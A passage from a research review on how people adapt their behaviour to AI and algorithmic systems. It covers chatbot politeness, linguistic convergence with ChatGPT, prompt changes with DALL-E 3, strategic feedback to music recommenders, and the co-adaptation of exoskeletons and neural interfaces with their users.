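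Rewriting messages at the time of use probably failed because the rewrites lost clues to what the customer wanted. If a customer types "charged twice" and the software turns it into a courteous question about her bill, the model may no longer recognize a request for a refund. Unlike a customer rephrasing her own message, the software has to infer what she meant.

None of these experiments measures how much accuracy the company loses when customers start writing to a chatbot. That would also require the original model's accuracy on messages to human agents, which Zhang and Yu don't report.

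### Converging on the chatbot's style

Zhang and Yu explain their results with communication accommodation theory, the idea that people adjust how they speak or write to suit the person they are addressing. People's language may become more like their partner's (convergence) or less like it (divergence). Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, describe two explanations for why people's language grows more alike. One is that people deliberately settle on shared terms to understand each other. The other is priming, in which hearing a word or construction makes a person more likely to use it soon afterwards, without intending to.

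If people react to a chatbot as they do to a person, they should also pick up its wording. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked for this in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that users of ChatGPT agreed to share. For any kind of word, she measured how far speaker B converges on speaker A as

P(B's reply contains it | A's message contained it) − P(B's reply contains it)

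Suppose a user's replies contain a word like "not" 30% of the time overall, but 38% of the time when ChatGPT has just used one. Her score is the difference, 0.08. A score of 0 means that ChatGPT's wording makes no difference, and a negative score means divergence, where she uses such words less often after ChatGPT does.

Blevins calculated scores for nine classes of function words and for 100 common nouns, most of them chosen because they have synonyms. For comparison, she did the same with two collections of English conversations between people, one about everyday life and one from a technical support forum:

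| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| People, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People, in everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical support | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical support | 0.020 | 0.103 |
| ChatGPT, to people | 0.068 | 0.442 |

People converged on ChatGPT about as much as they did on each other. The main exception was negation, where ChatGPT's users scored 0.081 for convergence and people talking to people scored close to zero. ChatGPT converged much more than people did, and Blevins found this imbalance in all eight languages she studied. She did not find that users consistently converged more as a conversation went on, but she cites another 2026 study, by Chen and colleagues, in which users' personal pronouns gradually became more like the chatbot's.

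The scores probably overstate how much people adapt. In a conversation about a dog, both sides will say "dog" more than usual, even if neither influences the other's choice of words. The problem is worse for nouns than for function words. It affects the human conversations too, but not necessarily to the same degree. The everyday conversations are also an imperfect baseline, because they are dialogues written by English learners rather than recordings of people chatting.

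### How both results can hold

Blevins concludes that people accommodate language models as they would another person, while Zhang and Yu conclude that people write to them differently. Both findings can be true, because convergence scores measure how a person responds to the other side's wording, not how she writes on average. For example, a hypothetical customer says "please" in 40% of her replies to human agents, and in 44% when the agent has just said it. With a chatbot, the figures are 20% and 24%. Her convergence score is the difference, 0.04 in both cases, even though she says "please" half as often to the chatbot.

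The studies also looked at different points in the conversation. Blevins analyzed replies, while Zhang and Yu analyzed messages from the stage at which the system is still identifying what the customer wants. At that stage, she has little or nothing to converge on and has to rely on what she expects a chatbot to be like. Expectations may set how formally people write from the start, and priming may then slightly shift their wording from one reply to the next. Earlier research is also mixed. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites one study in which people reserved softening phrases for human listeners and another in which they shifted their style toward the software's.

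Convergence may also depend on how well the chatbot writes. In a 2021 study that Blevins discusses, people did accommodate bots differently from humans. The study's explanation was that the bots' replies were often incoherent. Blevins suggests that people converge automatically on a chatbot once it is fluent enough. All her ChatGPT data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer, more fluent chatbots would be a good test of this.

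ChatGPT's high scores mean that the two sides adapt to each other within a conversation. Other language models also adapt to the other speaker. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models take over one side of existing conversations, and the models often reused more of the previous speaker's words than the original human had. When Kandra and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o with different writing styles talk to each other, the copies' sentence structures became more alike.

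A chatbot that mirrors its user's style in effect assumes that she wants replies in that style. This is often a mistake if she is terse only because she thinks software doesn't need courtesies, since she may still want a full and friendly answer. Her later messages are also harder to interpret, because she and the chatbot have been picking up some of each other's wording.

### Longer prompts for a better image generator

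People also change what they write when the system gets better. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured this with OpenAI's DALL-E, which generates images from written descriptions (prompts). The study randomly assigned 1,893 people to the older DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another program rewrote their prompts. Participants, who did not know which version they had, were asked to copy a target picture as closely as possible in at least ten attempts. The best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of the $4 fee.

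People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies, by 0.0164 on a measure of similarity, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This splits the gain into two parts, where Q is the average similarity for a given generator and set of prompts:

gain from the better model = Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, old prompts) = 0.0084

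gain from changed prompts = Q(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts) = 0.0079

The better model accounts for about 51% of the gain, and changed prompts for about 48%. The researchers estimated each part separately, so the two don't add up to exactly 100%. An engineer who tested DALL-E 3 only on stored prompts from DALL-E 2 users would have missed about half of the improvement.

The new prompts were 24% longer, and the difference in length grew over the ten attempts. The extra words seem to have been descriptive, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of both groups' prompts. The new prompts improved the better generator's copies but did not significantly improve DALL-E 2's.

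No participant switched generators, so the experiment compares people who learned DALL-E 3 with people who learned DALL-E 2. Someone with a year of DALL-E 2 habits might adapt to DALL-E 3 more slowly. The estimate of how much of the gain came from changed prompts is also imprecise. Its p-value was 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or from under a tenth of the gain to most of it.

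In a second experiment, 1,857 other people designed logos from short written briefs. DALL-E 3 again produced better results, but here the model itself accounted for 92.7% of the gain. Changes in people's prompts accounted for 7.2%, which was not significantly different from zero, although the prompts were again about 25% longer. Jahani and colleagues conclude that changing one's prompts matters when the task has a fixed target and much less when it is open-ended.

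This is plausible, since a longer description helps in copying a particular picture. But a similar calculation for the logos gives a range of up to about 16% of the gain, which overlaps with the range for the copying task. The two tasks were also judged differently. For the logos, a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, chose the better one in about 21 million pairs, and the researchers turned its choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If GPT-4.1 nano overlooked details that people had described, longer prompts would appear useless. The researchers tried to check its choices against those of human judges, but the humans often disagreed too much with one another to provide a standard.

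Automatic prompt rewriting did not replace people's own efforts. In the copying task, rewriting by GPT-4, DALL-E 3's default, removed 58% of the gain from the newer generator and often added details that weren't in the target picture. With the logos, where extra details could do less harm, rewriting made no significant difference. Even people in the plain DALL-E 3 group were partly adapting to the rewriter, because GPT-4 altered 59% of their prompts despite a hidden instruction to leave them alone, according to the preprint by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024).

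### Why a better system can call for more effort

It isn't obvious that people should work harder when the tool improves. Jahani and colleagues offer a simple model in which a person puts effort x into her prompts, and the quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the system's capability and s is her skill. Each unit of effort costs her k. She does best by choosing

x = ln(θs / k) / (θs)

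If k is close to zero, as the researchers assume, the formula implies that she will put in less effort as the system improves. For example, with k = 0.01, her optimal effort falls from 7.8 to 4.6 when θs rises from 0.5 to 1, because the better system gets her near the maximum with less effort.

The participants did the opposite, if prompt length is a fair measure of effort. The formula may not account for DALL-E 2's inability to use a detailed description, which made writing one largely a waste of time. Supplying details becomes worthwhile once a system can follow them. Participants had to discover this by trial and error, and David Holtz, one of the researchers, expects that users will have to keep doing so. "Every model is going to have its idiosyncrasies that you need to learn," he says in Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes*.

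### Changed wording and unchanged goals

In these studies, people changed their phrasing, the effort they put into it, and probably their expectations of the system, much as they do with voice assistants. Nothing in the studies suggests that anyone's values changed. The evidence is strongest for the image-copying task, because the researchers assigned the targets at random and paid everyone for the same result. People using DALL-E 3 wrote longer prompts, but they had no more reason to want detail than people using DALL-E 2. A reward learner that treated prompt length as a sign of how much detail someone wants would have wrongly inferred that the two groups had different values.

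The evidence from the customer messages is less direct. Customers told the chatbot about as much as they told human agents, which suggests that they wanted their problems solved just as much. Their bluntness doesn't show that they had stopped caring about courtesy. A person who values being considerate to people has no reason to thank a program that she believes has no feelings. If she learns that an employee may read her messages, she can become polite again without her values changing.

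A company that treats politeness as a sign of satisfaction could misread its customers when it moves them from human agents to a chatbot. If they write as the customers in the Amazon study did, their average politeness score will fall by about 13%, and the company may conclude that they dislike the new service. They may dislike it, but the drop would be poor evidence of that, since it could appear in their first message, before the chatbot has replied.

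The WildChat study is least informative about values. Someone who adopts ChatGPT's words for a subject might gradually adopt its view too, but counts of pronouns and nouns wouldn't show this, and the conversations in the study had at most ten exchanges. Unlike benchmarks that give a chatbot a user whose preferences change, the study also had no record of what people wanted at the beginning and end of a conversation.

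## Listeners who act to train their recommendations

Some people who use music apps choose their likes and skips to change what the app plays later. This strategic behavior is hard to find in an app's own records, because a like from someone who loves a song looks the same as a like from someone who only wants more songs of that kind. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) looked for it with an experiment that changed what people believed about an algorithm without changing how it chose their songs.

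### Naive and strategic listeners

The experiment is based on a model with two kinds of listener. At each step t, from 1 to T, the app plays a song Z_t and the listener responds with some behavior B_t, such as skipping the song or playing it to the end. Her response is worth U(Z_t, B_t) to her. A naive listener chooses the best response to the current song:

B_t = the B that maximizes U(Z_t, B)

A strategic listener also considers the songs that will follow. She has a belief, A, about how the app turns her responses into recommendations. She chooses a policy π, a rule for responding to any song, so that

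π = the policy that maximizes E[U(Z_1, B_1) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

where E is the average over the songs she would expect to hear if the app worked as A describes. Her belief determines what she does, whether or not it is correct.

A two-step example shows why she might skip a song she likes. Suppose the app plays a cheesy pop song that is worth 3 to her if she listens and 0 if she skips it. She believes that if she listens, the next song will be a poor imitation, worth 1. If she skips, she expects a song by her favorite band, worth 5. Her two options are:

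listen now: 3 + 1 = 4

skip now: 0 + 5 = 5

A naive listener plays the song, but a strategic one skips it. If the strategic listener then reads that the app learns only from likes, she can play the song without liking it and get 3 + 5 = 8.

A reward learner that assumes she is naive will infer from the skip that the song is worth less than 0 to her. With a correct model of her beliefs, it could infer only that the song is worth less than 4, because she expects skipping to make the next song better by 4.

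### A music player with random songs

In the model, a strategic listener changes her behavior depending on what she believes about the algorithm and whether she expects recommendations later, while a naive listener behaves the same regardless. Cen and her co-authors therefore randomized both factors.

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behavior. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions on a custom music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196 popular ones, regardless of what participants did, so no group could get better songs by training it.

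Half the participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their preferences and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the researchers would use the study to learn what music the general population likes. In a warm-up session, the researchers then asked everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another group read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A third group was told nothing about how it learned.

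The table compares each of the first two information groups with the group that got no information, and people who expected recommendations with people who didn't:

| | Heard that likes and dislikes count more | Heard that listening time counts more | Expected recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | No significant change | No significant change | +3.0 |
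| Clicks on other controls | No significant change | No significant change | +6.9 |
| Average time per song | No significant change | No significant change | Roughly a fifth to a quarter shorter |
| Variation in time per song | Smaller (p = 0.06) | Larger (p = 0.06) | Smaller |

People who had read that likes and dislikes counted more used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who had read about listening time. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give 1.8. Only 4% of the first group rated one song or none, compared with 15% of those given no information and 23% of those who had read about listening time.

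The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' musical tastes should have been about the same on average. The difference in button use is good evidence that people adapted their behavior, and it came from a short change in the instructions. A learner that treats a missing like as indifference would estimate that people in the listening-time group liked the music less.

But the experiment doesn't show that anyone skipped a song they liked or pressed "like" on one they didn't. The main measure adds likes and dislikes together, so it shows how much people used the buttons, not whether their ratings were sincere. If the listening-time group rated fewer songs but rated them honestly, a system that learned only from the ratings it received would have less data but might still infer their tastes correctly.

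Participants who expected recommendations moved through songs faster, so they had more songs to rate in the same five minutes. The share of songs they rated was not significantly higher, which suggests that much of the increase in ratings came from hearing more songs. Sampling songs quickly could itself be strategic, as Cen and colleagues interpret it, since it gives an algorithm more to learn from. It could also be what people naturally do when they think a study is about discovering music.

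### Did participants do what they thought was wanted?

A participant who reads that the algorithm tracks likes may take this as a request to press "like", a response psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain the results, partly because people also changed behavior that the instructions hadn't mentioned. For example, the group that read about listening time used likes and dislikes less. But those participants had read that listening time would count for more, so someone eager to cooperate might well have concluded that the buttons mattered less.

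The researchers also point out that people who read about likes and dislikes varied their listening time less. They call this change significant when making the argument, but they report in their results section that it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another argument is that age groups responded differently to the prospect of recommendations. Younger people mainly skipped more songs within five seconds, while older people mainly used the buttons and controls more. Only the difference in skipping was significant, and people of different ages might also have different ideas about what a researcher wants.

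The comparison between participants who did and didn't expect recommendations is better evidence against a demand effect. Each participant saw only one description of the study, and neither description named a behavior that the researchers wanted or would track. Those who expected recommendations still used every control more. Participants who used music apps more than once a week, and so perhaps had more to gain from good recommendations, rated 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations. Less frequent users rated 1.5 more, and the difference between these increases was significant (p = 0.03).

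One result fits the model poorly. If people used the buttons to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should have changed behavior most among those who expected recommendations. It changed behavior by about the same proportion whether or not people expected them, which Cen and colleagues call surprising. People may have brought habits from real music apps, a possibility the researchers had allowed for. I think it's also likely that many participants wanted the algorithm to understand them, so they used whichever signal they had read it would use. That would still be adapted behavior, but meant to communicate rather than to steer their own recommendations.

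Asking people whether they adapt may miss those who do so without noticing. After the experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. But the information about likes and listening time had similar effects on those who said they hadn't changed.

### What people say they do on real platforms

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. They had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly describing strategic behavior, 28% as describing none and 25% as unclear.

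The 47% is a rough figure. The share varied widely between ChatGPT's sorting sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also included two examples of strategic behavior, which may have prompted people to remember or exaggerate their own.

The answers themselves are more informative because they describe behavior that the experiment couldn't measure. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song that they "hated", hoping to hear more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. One explained that "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow". Several used private browsing or separate accounts to keep a passing interest, or a friend's taste, out of their recommendations. One YouTube user tried to be "purposefully unpredictable", giving likes to videos they disliked and dislikes to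 videos they enjoyed.

A learner can't correct for all this with a single adjustment, because the errors go in opposite directions. It would underestimate how much a listener enjoys songs if she withholds likes from them, and overestimate it if she clicks "like" on songs she hates. Averaged over many users, these errors might partly cancel out, but each user would still get the wrong songs.

Some users know that platforms learn from behavior such as how long they watch a video, so a company that ignores likes and relies on this behavior instead may not avoid the problem. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some quickly skipped posts they disliked, or deliberately clicked on interesting ones to get more like them. The researchers call this "intentional implicit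 feedback" and found that people often used it to make their feeds more varied or more relevant. The interviews don't show how common the practice is among less active users.

People may also act to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports that 32 of 100 people surveyed online said they had interacted with or avoided content to influence other users' feeds. For example, some readers on TikTok have organized to promote books by marginalized authors. A like given for this reason may reveal something about what a reader values, but not which book she wants to read next.

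### Why old data can mislead a new algorithm

The Lucas critique applies to recommendation algorithms as well as to economic policies, since data collected under one algorithm or policy may not show how people would behave under another. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) modeled this problem mathematically in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. In their model, a platform starts with a fixed set of possible user types. It records what a user clicks on, updates the probability that she is each type and recommends content to match. The user knows how the platform works and chooses the strategy that is best for her in the long run, taking into account the effort of departing from her naive behavior.

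Their main illustration is a film service that sorts users into only three types: horror fans, comedy fans and people who like everything. In an example with my own numbers, the service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user enjoys six of the horror films and five of the comedies. If she clicks on every film she enjoys, the service will class her as liking everything and recommend all 20 films equally. If she clicks only on horror films, it will recommend only horror.

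Now suppose that the service introduces a filter for toxic content, which happens to remove four horror films she enjoys and four comedies she doesn't. The table shows the share of recommended films that she would enjoy:

| What she clicks on | What the service recommends | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she enjoys | Everything | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
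| Only horror films | Horror films | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Only comedies | Comedies | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Before the filter, she does best by pretending to like only horror. This also benefits the service, because she clicks on 60% of its recommendations instead of 55%. Cen and colleagues proved more generally that strategic users can help a platform when users and platform want similar enough things and the algorithm stays the same.

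When the service considers the filter, it has records of her clicking on six particular horror films and ignoring comedies, even when it occasionally recommends one at random. From these records, its engineers would predict that the filter will reduce her click rate from 60% to 33%, and they might decide against it. But once she understood the new system, she would start clicking on comedies, and the rate would rise to 83%.

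A more flexible model of users doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. Cen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the prediction for strategic users can be almost as wrong as possible, even if the platform can represent nearly any pattern of clicks and the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one. For naive users, a more detailed model can make the error arbitrarily small, provided that the new algorithm doesn't respond too sharply to small differences between users. The result for strategic users is a worst case, because the proof uses preferences chosen to make the prediction fail. It shows that past data can mislead a platform badly, but not how often this happens.

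The same problem can affect a live test of a new algorithm. People may click "like" more often with the new version because they like its recommendations less and want to push it toward something better. The company may then wrongly conclude that they prefer the new version.

A recommender that learns from people's behavior under one set of conditions can keep acting on it after those conditions change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment with a content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender, which had learned from behavior the campaign produced and changed people's feeds to match.

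The study shows that a temporary change in behavior can have lasting effects when an algorithm learns from it. It didn't test strategic behavior, since people could have responded to the campaign without thinking about their future recommendations. The lasting rise in engagement also doesn't prove that the recommender was wrong about anyone's tastes. The paper suggests that well-designed campaigns could help a platform discover tastes it had missed, and some users may have found content they wanted.

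### Would people stop if they trusted the platform?

Cen and colleagues propose that platforms remove the reason for acting strategically. They call a platform κ-trustworthy for a user if

u(strategic) ≤ u(naive) and u(naive) ≥ κ

where u is her long-run payoff in the worst case, and κ is some minimum level. The first condition means that she can't do better by acting strategically. By itself this isn't enough, because a platform that recommended only videos everyone hates would also satisfy it. The second condition requires that naive behavior get her something worthwhile.

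The film service fails the first condition, because the user gets 60% by pretending and only 55% by clicking on what she enjoys. If the service could represent someone who likes those particular 11 films, it could recommend them, and she would have no reason to hide that she likes any of them. But Cen and colleagues proved that adding more user types can make things worse for the platform, because a user who relied on being misclassified may have to move further from her natural behavior.

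Their practical suggestions are to let people choose among several algorithms, such as personalized and chronological feeds, and to give them easy ways to say when recommendations are wrong. The first would help someone who wants different things in different moods. To illustrate the second, suppose the listener in the two-step example had a button for "I'm enjoying this, but don't play more like it". She could listen to the cheesy song and still hear her favorite band next, for a total of 8. Her listening time would then accurately reflect how much she enjoyed the song, and she could use the button to show what she wanted next.

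A trustworthy platform, by definition, gives people no reason to act strategically. Cen and colleagues argue for menus and feedback buttons but don't test with users whether these make a platform trustworthy in practice. The music-player experiment gives some reason for caution. The player already had like and dislike buttons, and how much people used them depended on what they had read about the algorithm. A general-purpose feedback button may therefore become another way for people to steer their recommendations, unless its meaning is as specific as in the example.

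People would also have to know that they no longer need to steer their recommendations. The theory assumes that users understand the algorithm perfectly, but real listeners have to guess. In the music-player experiment, participants changed their behavior because of what they had read, even though the songs stayed random. A listener who wrongly believes that playing a song once will fill her queue with similar songs will keep skipping, however well the app is designed. Better recommendations would also do little about some of the other motives in the survey, such as hiding an embarrassing search from advertisers.

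A direct test would repeat the music-player experiment and give half the participants a separate button for steering future recommendations. If the button reduces the need to steer with likes, what participants read about the algorithm should affect their use of likes less in the half that has the button than in the half that doesn't. A fuller test would let people learn how the app works from experience, as they do outside the laboratory.

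Companies may not always want to stop people from acting strategically. Fedorova and colleagues modeled a recommender that learns too little about a minority's tastes and so shows them whatever is popular. If enough other users deliberately promote something the minority likes, the recommender learns the pattern and gives the minority better recommendations. Under common assumptions about what a platform wants, the platform gains too, because its recommendations become more accurate or people interact with more content. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, this significantly improved recommendations for the targeted readers and hardly changed the recommender's overall accuracy. However, the promoters' likes no longer show what they want to read.

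## Learning to walk with an exoskeleton

People who wear a powered exoskeleton change their behavior mostly because their bodies learn to move with the machine, more than by deliberate choice. This process is called motor adaptation. An ankle exoskeleton is a frame attached to the shin and shoe, with a motor that helps push the foot off the ground. The best strength and timing of the push can differ from person to person, so engineers use human-in-the-loop optimization, in which the device tries a series of settings on the wearer, measures how well each one works, and uses the results to choose what to try next. Some versions estimate the wearer's energy use from her breathing. In others, the wearer says which of two settings she prefers.

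The wearer keeps improving while the device is testing its settings, so early measurements show how a novice walks. In a made-up example, a novice uses 3.0 watts per kilogram of body weight to walk when the exoskeleton pushes gently and 3.2 when it pushes strongly. After a few hours of practice, she uses 2.6 with the gentle push and 2.2 with the strong one. A device that compared the two on her first day would choose the gentle push, even though she uses less energy with the strong one after practice.

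### Ten hours on a treadmill

In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) measured how much of an exoskeleton's benefit depends on practice. Fifteen healthy young adults who had never worn an exoskeleton each walked on a treadmill for nearly ten hours over a test day and five training days. On the test day they tried a generic setting, the average of the best settings for ten people in a two-day pilot study. They then trained in three groups of five, and each training day began with a 72-minute session that differed by group.

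In the continued-optimization group, each session had four rounds of nine two-minute trials. Each round began with the generic setting, followed by seven random variations on the optimizer's current best guess, and ended with the updated guess. The optimizer ranked the settings by estimated energy use and moved the next round toward the better ones. Each day it continued from where it had stopped the day before. In the re-optimization group, the optimizer restarted from the same point each day, so people kept experiencing a wide range of settings. The static group walked only with the generic setting.

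On the test day, the generic setting reduced energy use by 10% on average, compared with wearing the exoskeleton with its assistance turned off. By the end of training, the savings were:

| Group | Generic setting | Customized setting |
|---|---|---|
| Continued optimization | 31% | 39% |
| Static | 28% | Not tested |
| Re-optimization | 18% | 12% |

Poggensee and Collins attribute about a quarter of the 39% saving to the assistance itself, which saved novices 10 percentage points. They attribute about half (21 points) to training and the remaining 8 or 9 points to customization.

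This breakdown is approximate because the 10% is an average over all fifteen people, some of whom used more energy with the assistance than without it, while the other two figures come from only five. Some of the gain from customization may also have little to do with individual differences. The optimizer settled on a stronger and later push than the generic one, and the best timing for the peak was almost the same for everyone, so a better generic setting might have captured part of the gain.

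The pilot study is an example of measuring people too early. Its ten participants had one day to get used to the exoskeleton and one day of optimization. Their best settings had an average peak strength of 0.54 newton-meters per kilogram. After five days, the continued-optimization group reached 0.68, about 26% higher, and was still rising. Poggensee and Collins think the pilot's value was lower because its participants had not fully adapted.

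The kind of practice also affected what people learned. The re-optimization group trained as much as the continued-optimization group but saved much less energy. Its members may have learned a cautious way of walking that worked tolerably with every setting but took advantage of none. If so, the device's method of searching for a good setting partly determined how people walked when it measured them.

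### How long adaptation takes

To estimate how long people took to adapt, Poggensee and Collins fitted a curve to their energy use with the generic setting:

energy use after t minutes = a + b · e^(−ωt)

Here a is the level at which energy use settles, b is how far above it the wearer starts, and ω is how fast the difference shrinks. The curve came within 5% of its final level after 109 minutes of assisted walking. The continued-optimization group took 131 minutes and the static group took 218, although they ended up with similar energy savings.

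Other devices may be easier to learn. In *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit*, people walked with a load while wearing a suit that assisted their hips. The suit reduced the energy they used by 6.2% in the first session and 10.5% in the third, after which the reduction leveled off, so two 20-minute sessions may have been enough to learn to use it. Five months after training ended, the reduction was still 10.1%.

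*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) gives a much longer figure, about 330 minutes, for the time that people and exoskeletons take to stabilize together. The figure comes from the 2021 experiment and is based on the five people in the continued-optimization group walking with their customized settings. The optimizer was still changing those settings, so the figure combines changes in the wearer with changes in the device. It is also imprecise. When the researchers resampled their data, the middle half of the estimates ran from 184 to 557 minutes, and the group had only 540 minutes of assisted walking in total.

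Poggensee and Collins doubted that the system had stabilized by then. They suspected that energy use leveled off because the optimizer was trying a narrower range of settings. The push was still getting stronger, and they estimated from a fitted curve that its strength would take 1,908 minutes to settle.

### One model for the body and another for the preference

Optimizing for low energy use assumes that this is what the wearer wants, but she might prefer to walk faster or feel steadier. Asking which setting she prefers avoids this assumption but doesn't reveal why she prefers it, so a new device would have to start asking again. Park and Collins propose learning two models at once:

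setting → outcomes → reward

The forward model predicts how an exoskeleton setting will affect this wearer, such as how much energy she will use. The inverse model estimates how much she values each combination of outcomes. Motor adaptation can change the forward model while her reward function stays fixed, so the learner represents her adapted behavior separately from her values.

Learning proceeds in a loop:

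1. The program chooses a setting, and the wearer walks with it.
2. Sensors measure the outcomes.
3. The wearer says whether she prefers this setting to the previous one.
4. The program refits the forward model to all the settings and outcomes so far. If she is adapting, it gives recent trials more weight, and it chooses how much more by checking which weighting best predicts trials held back from the fit.
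5. The program updates the inverse model using the Boltzmann formula for two options, estimating the rationality parameter β along with the reward.

The program stores her answer as a comparison between two sets of measured outcomes, not between two settings. Suppose she says on the first day that she prefers a tiring but steady walk to an easy but wobbly one. A month later, she may have improved enough that the setting that made her wobble no longer does. The forward model then has to change, but her answer is still good evidence about how she weighs effort against steadiness.

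To choose the next setting, the program predicts the outcomes of each setting on a shortlist and how likely she is to prefer them, then calculates how both models would change after either answer. It picks the setting expected to leave the least uncertainty about close choices in a set of other settings. A setting can be worth trying because the answer would reveal her preferences, or because it would help the program predict which outcomes it can produce. After the last trial, the program selects the setting with the highest expected reward, without further testing.

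### What the simulations tested

Park and Collins have not yet tried the method on people. They ran it on 30 simulated wearers, randomly generating how settings affected each wearer's outcomes and how outcomes determined reward. The program needed 413 comparisons to predict preferences between new pairs of outcomes with 10% error, while choosing settings at random took 958. At two minutes each, 413 comparisons take almost 14 hours, longer than anyone walked in the 2021 experiment. When the test left out pairs that the wearer valued almost equally, about 50 comparisons were enough. That is 100 minutes of walking, so a real beginner would give nearly all those answers while still learning to use the device.

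These counts come from simulated wearers who don't adapt. In a separate test, the wearers' responses gradually shifted from a beginner's to an expert's, with 95% of the change complete after 200 comparisons, or 400 minutes. Late in the run, giving recent trials more weight made the forward model modestly more accurate than weighting all trials equally.

Park and Collins call 400 minutes a conservative choice because it is longer than 330 minutes. But they were simulating how a wearer's response to a given setting changes, and the closest measurement of that is the 109 minutes for the generic setting. However, if the slow increase in push strength reflects a longer adaptation in the wearer's body, as Poggensee and Collins suggest it may, some of the drift could last almost five times as long as in the simulation.

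Once the program had learned a simulated wearer's reward function, it could also choose settings under new constraints without further questions. Park and Collins restricted four of the eight controls in 210 different ways, as a change of hardware might, and had the program choose again. Its choices came closer to the best available setting than those of versions that had selected their questions by other methods.

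### When the separation fails

The two-model design depends on measuring everything the wearer cares about. Suppose effort and unsteadiness each subtract from her reward. A gentle push gives her an effort of 4 and no unsteadiness, for a reward of −4. A strong push reduces her effort to 2, but on the first day it makes her unsteady by 3, for a reward of −5, so she prefers the gentle push. With practice, her unsteadiness under the strong push falls to 1, which raises its reward to −3, and she now prefers it. A learner that measures both effort and unsteadiness can explain both preferences with the same reward function.

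If the device measures only effort, the same answers contradict each other, because she first chose an effort of 4 over 2 and later chose 2 over 4. The learning algorithm may fit this as noise and give effort little weight, or an engineer may conclude that her values have changed. In Park and Collins's simulations, leaving out outcomes that mattered to the wearer sharply increased errors in predicting her preferences, while adding irrelevant ones did much less harm. They recommend keeping any outcome that might plausibly matter.

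Practice may also change which gait a person wants. A new wearer might want to walk as she always has, and later care more about speed and less about how her gait looks. Her preference between the same two gaits would then reverse, even with perfect sensors. The program reduces the weight of old trials only in its forward model. Its inverse model counts her first answer as heavily as her latest one, so it would average her old preferences with her new ones. None of the published simulations included a changing reward function.

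The 2021 experiment did not measure preferences directly, but it hints that preferences between settings change. It does not show why. Many participants disliked the assistance at first and thought the generic push was too strong, but they had become more comfortable by the end. They may have been walking more steadily, or the same push may have felt weaker. Poggensee and Collins suggest both physical changes, such as stronger muscles at other joints, and changes in how people perceive the assistance. A change in perception is particularly awkward for the two-model design, because a torque sensor would give the same reading before and after it.

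A device that relied on first-day preferences could also keep people from adapting. If it reduced the push because a beginner disliked it, she would get little practice with a strong push and might never learn that she could get used to it.

### A cursor controlled by muscle signals

A neural interface turns signals from the nervous system or muscles into commands for a device. It is co-adaptive if the decoder, the program that translates the signals, keeps adjusting while the user learns. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues tested one with 14 people, who tensed their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. They model the interaction as a game in which the user tries to reach the target with little effort, and the decoder reduces errors while limiting changes to its settings.

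The researchers recorded the decoder's side of the loop directly and estimated the user's side as an "encoder", a linear rule that predicts muscle activity from the task, including the positions of the target and cursor. Orange's *co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans* reports that the decoder updated every 20 seconds, and that people performed worse and changed their muscle strategy less when it learned quickly. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) showed that, under the assumptions of its model, co-adaptation can't outperform the best possible fixed decoder with a user who learns it optimally.

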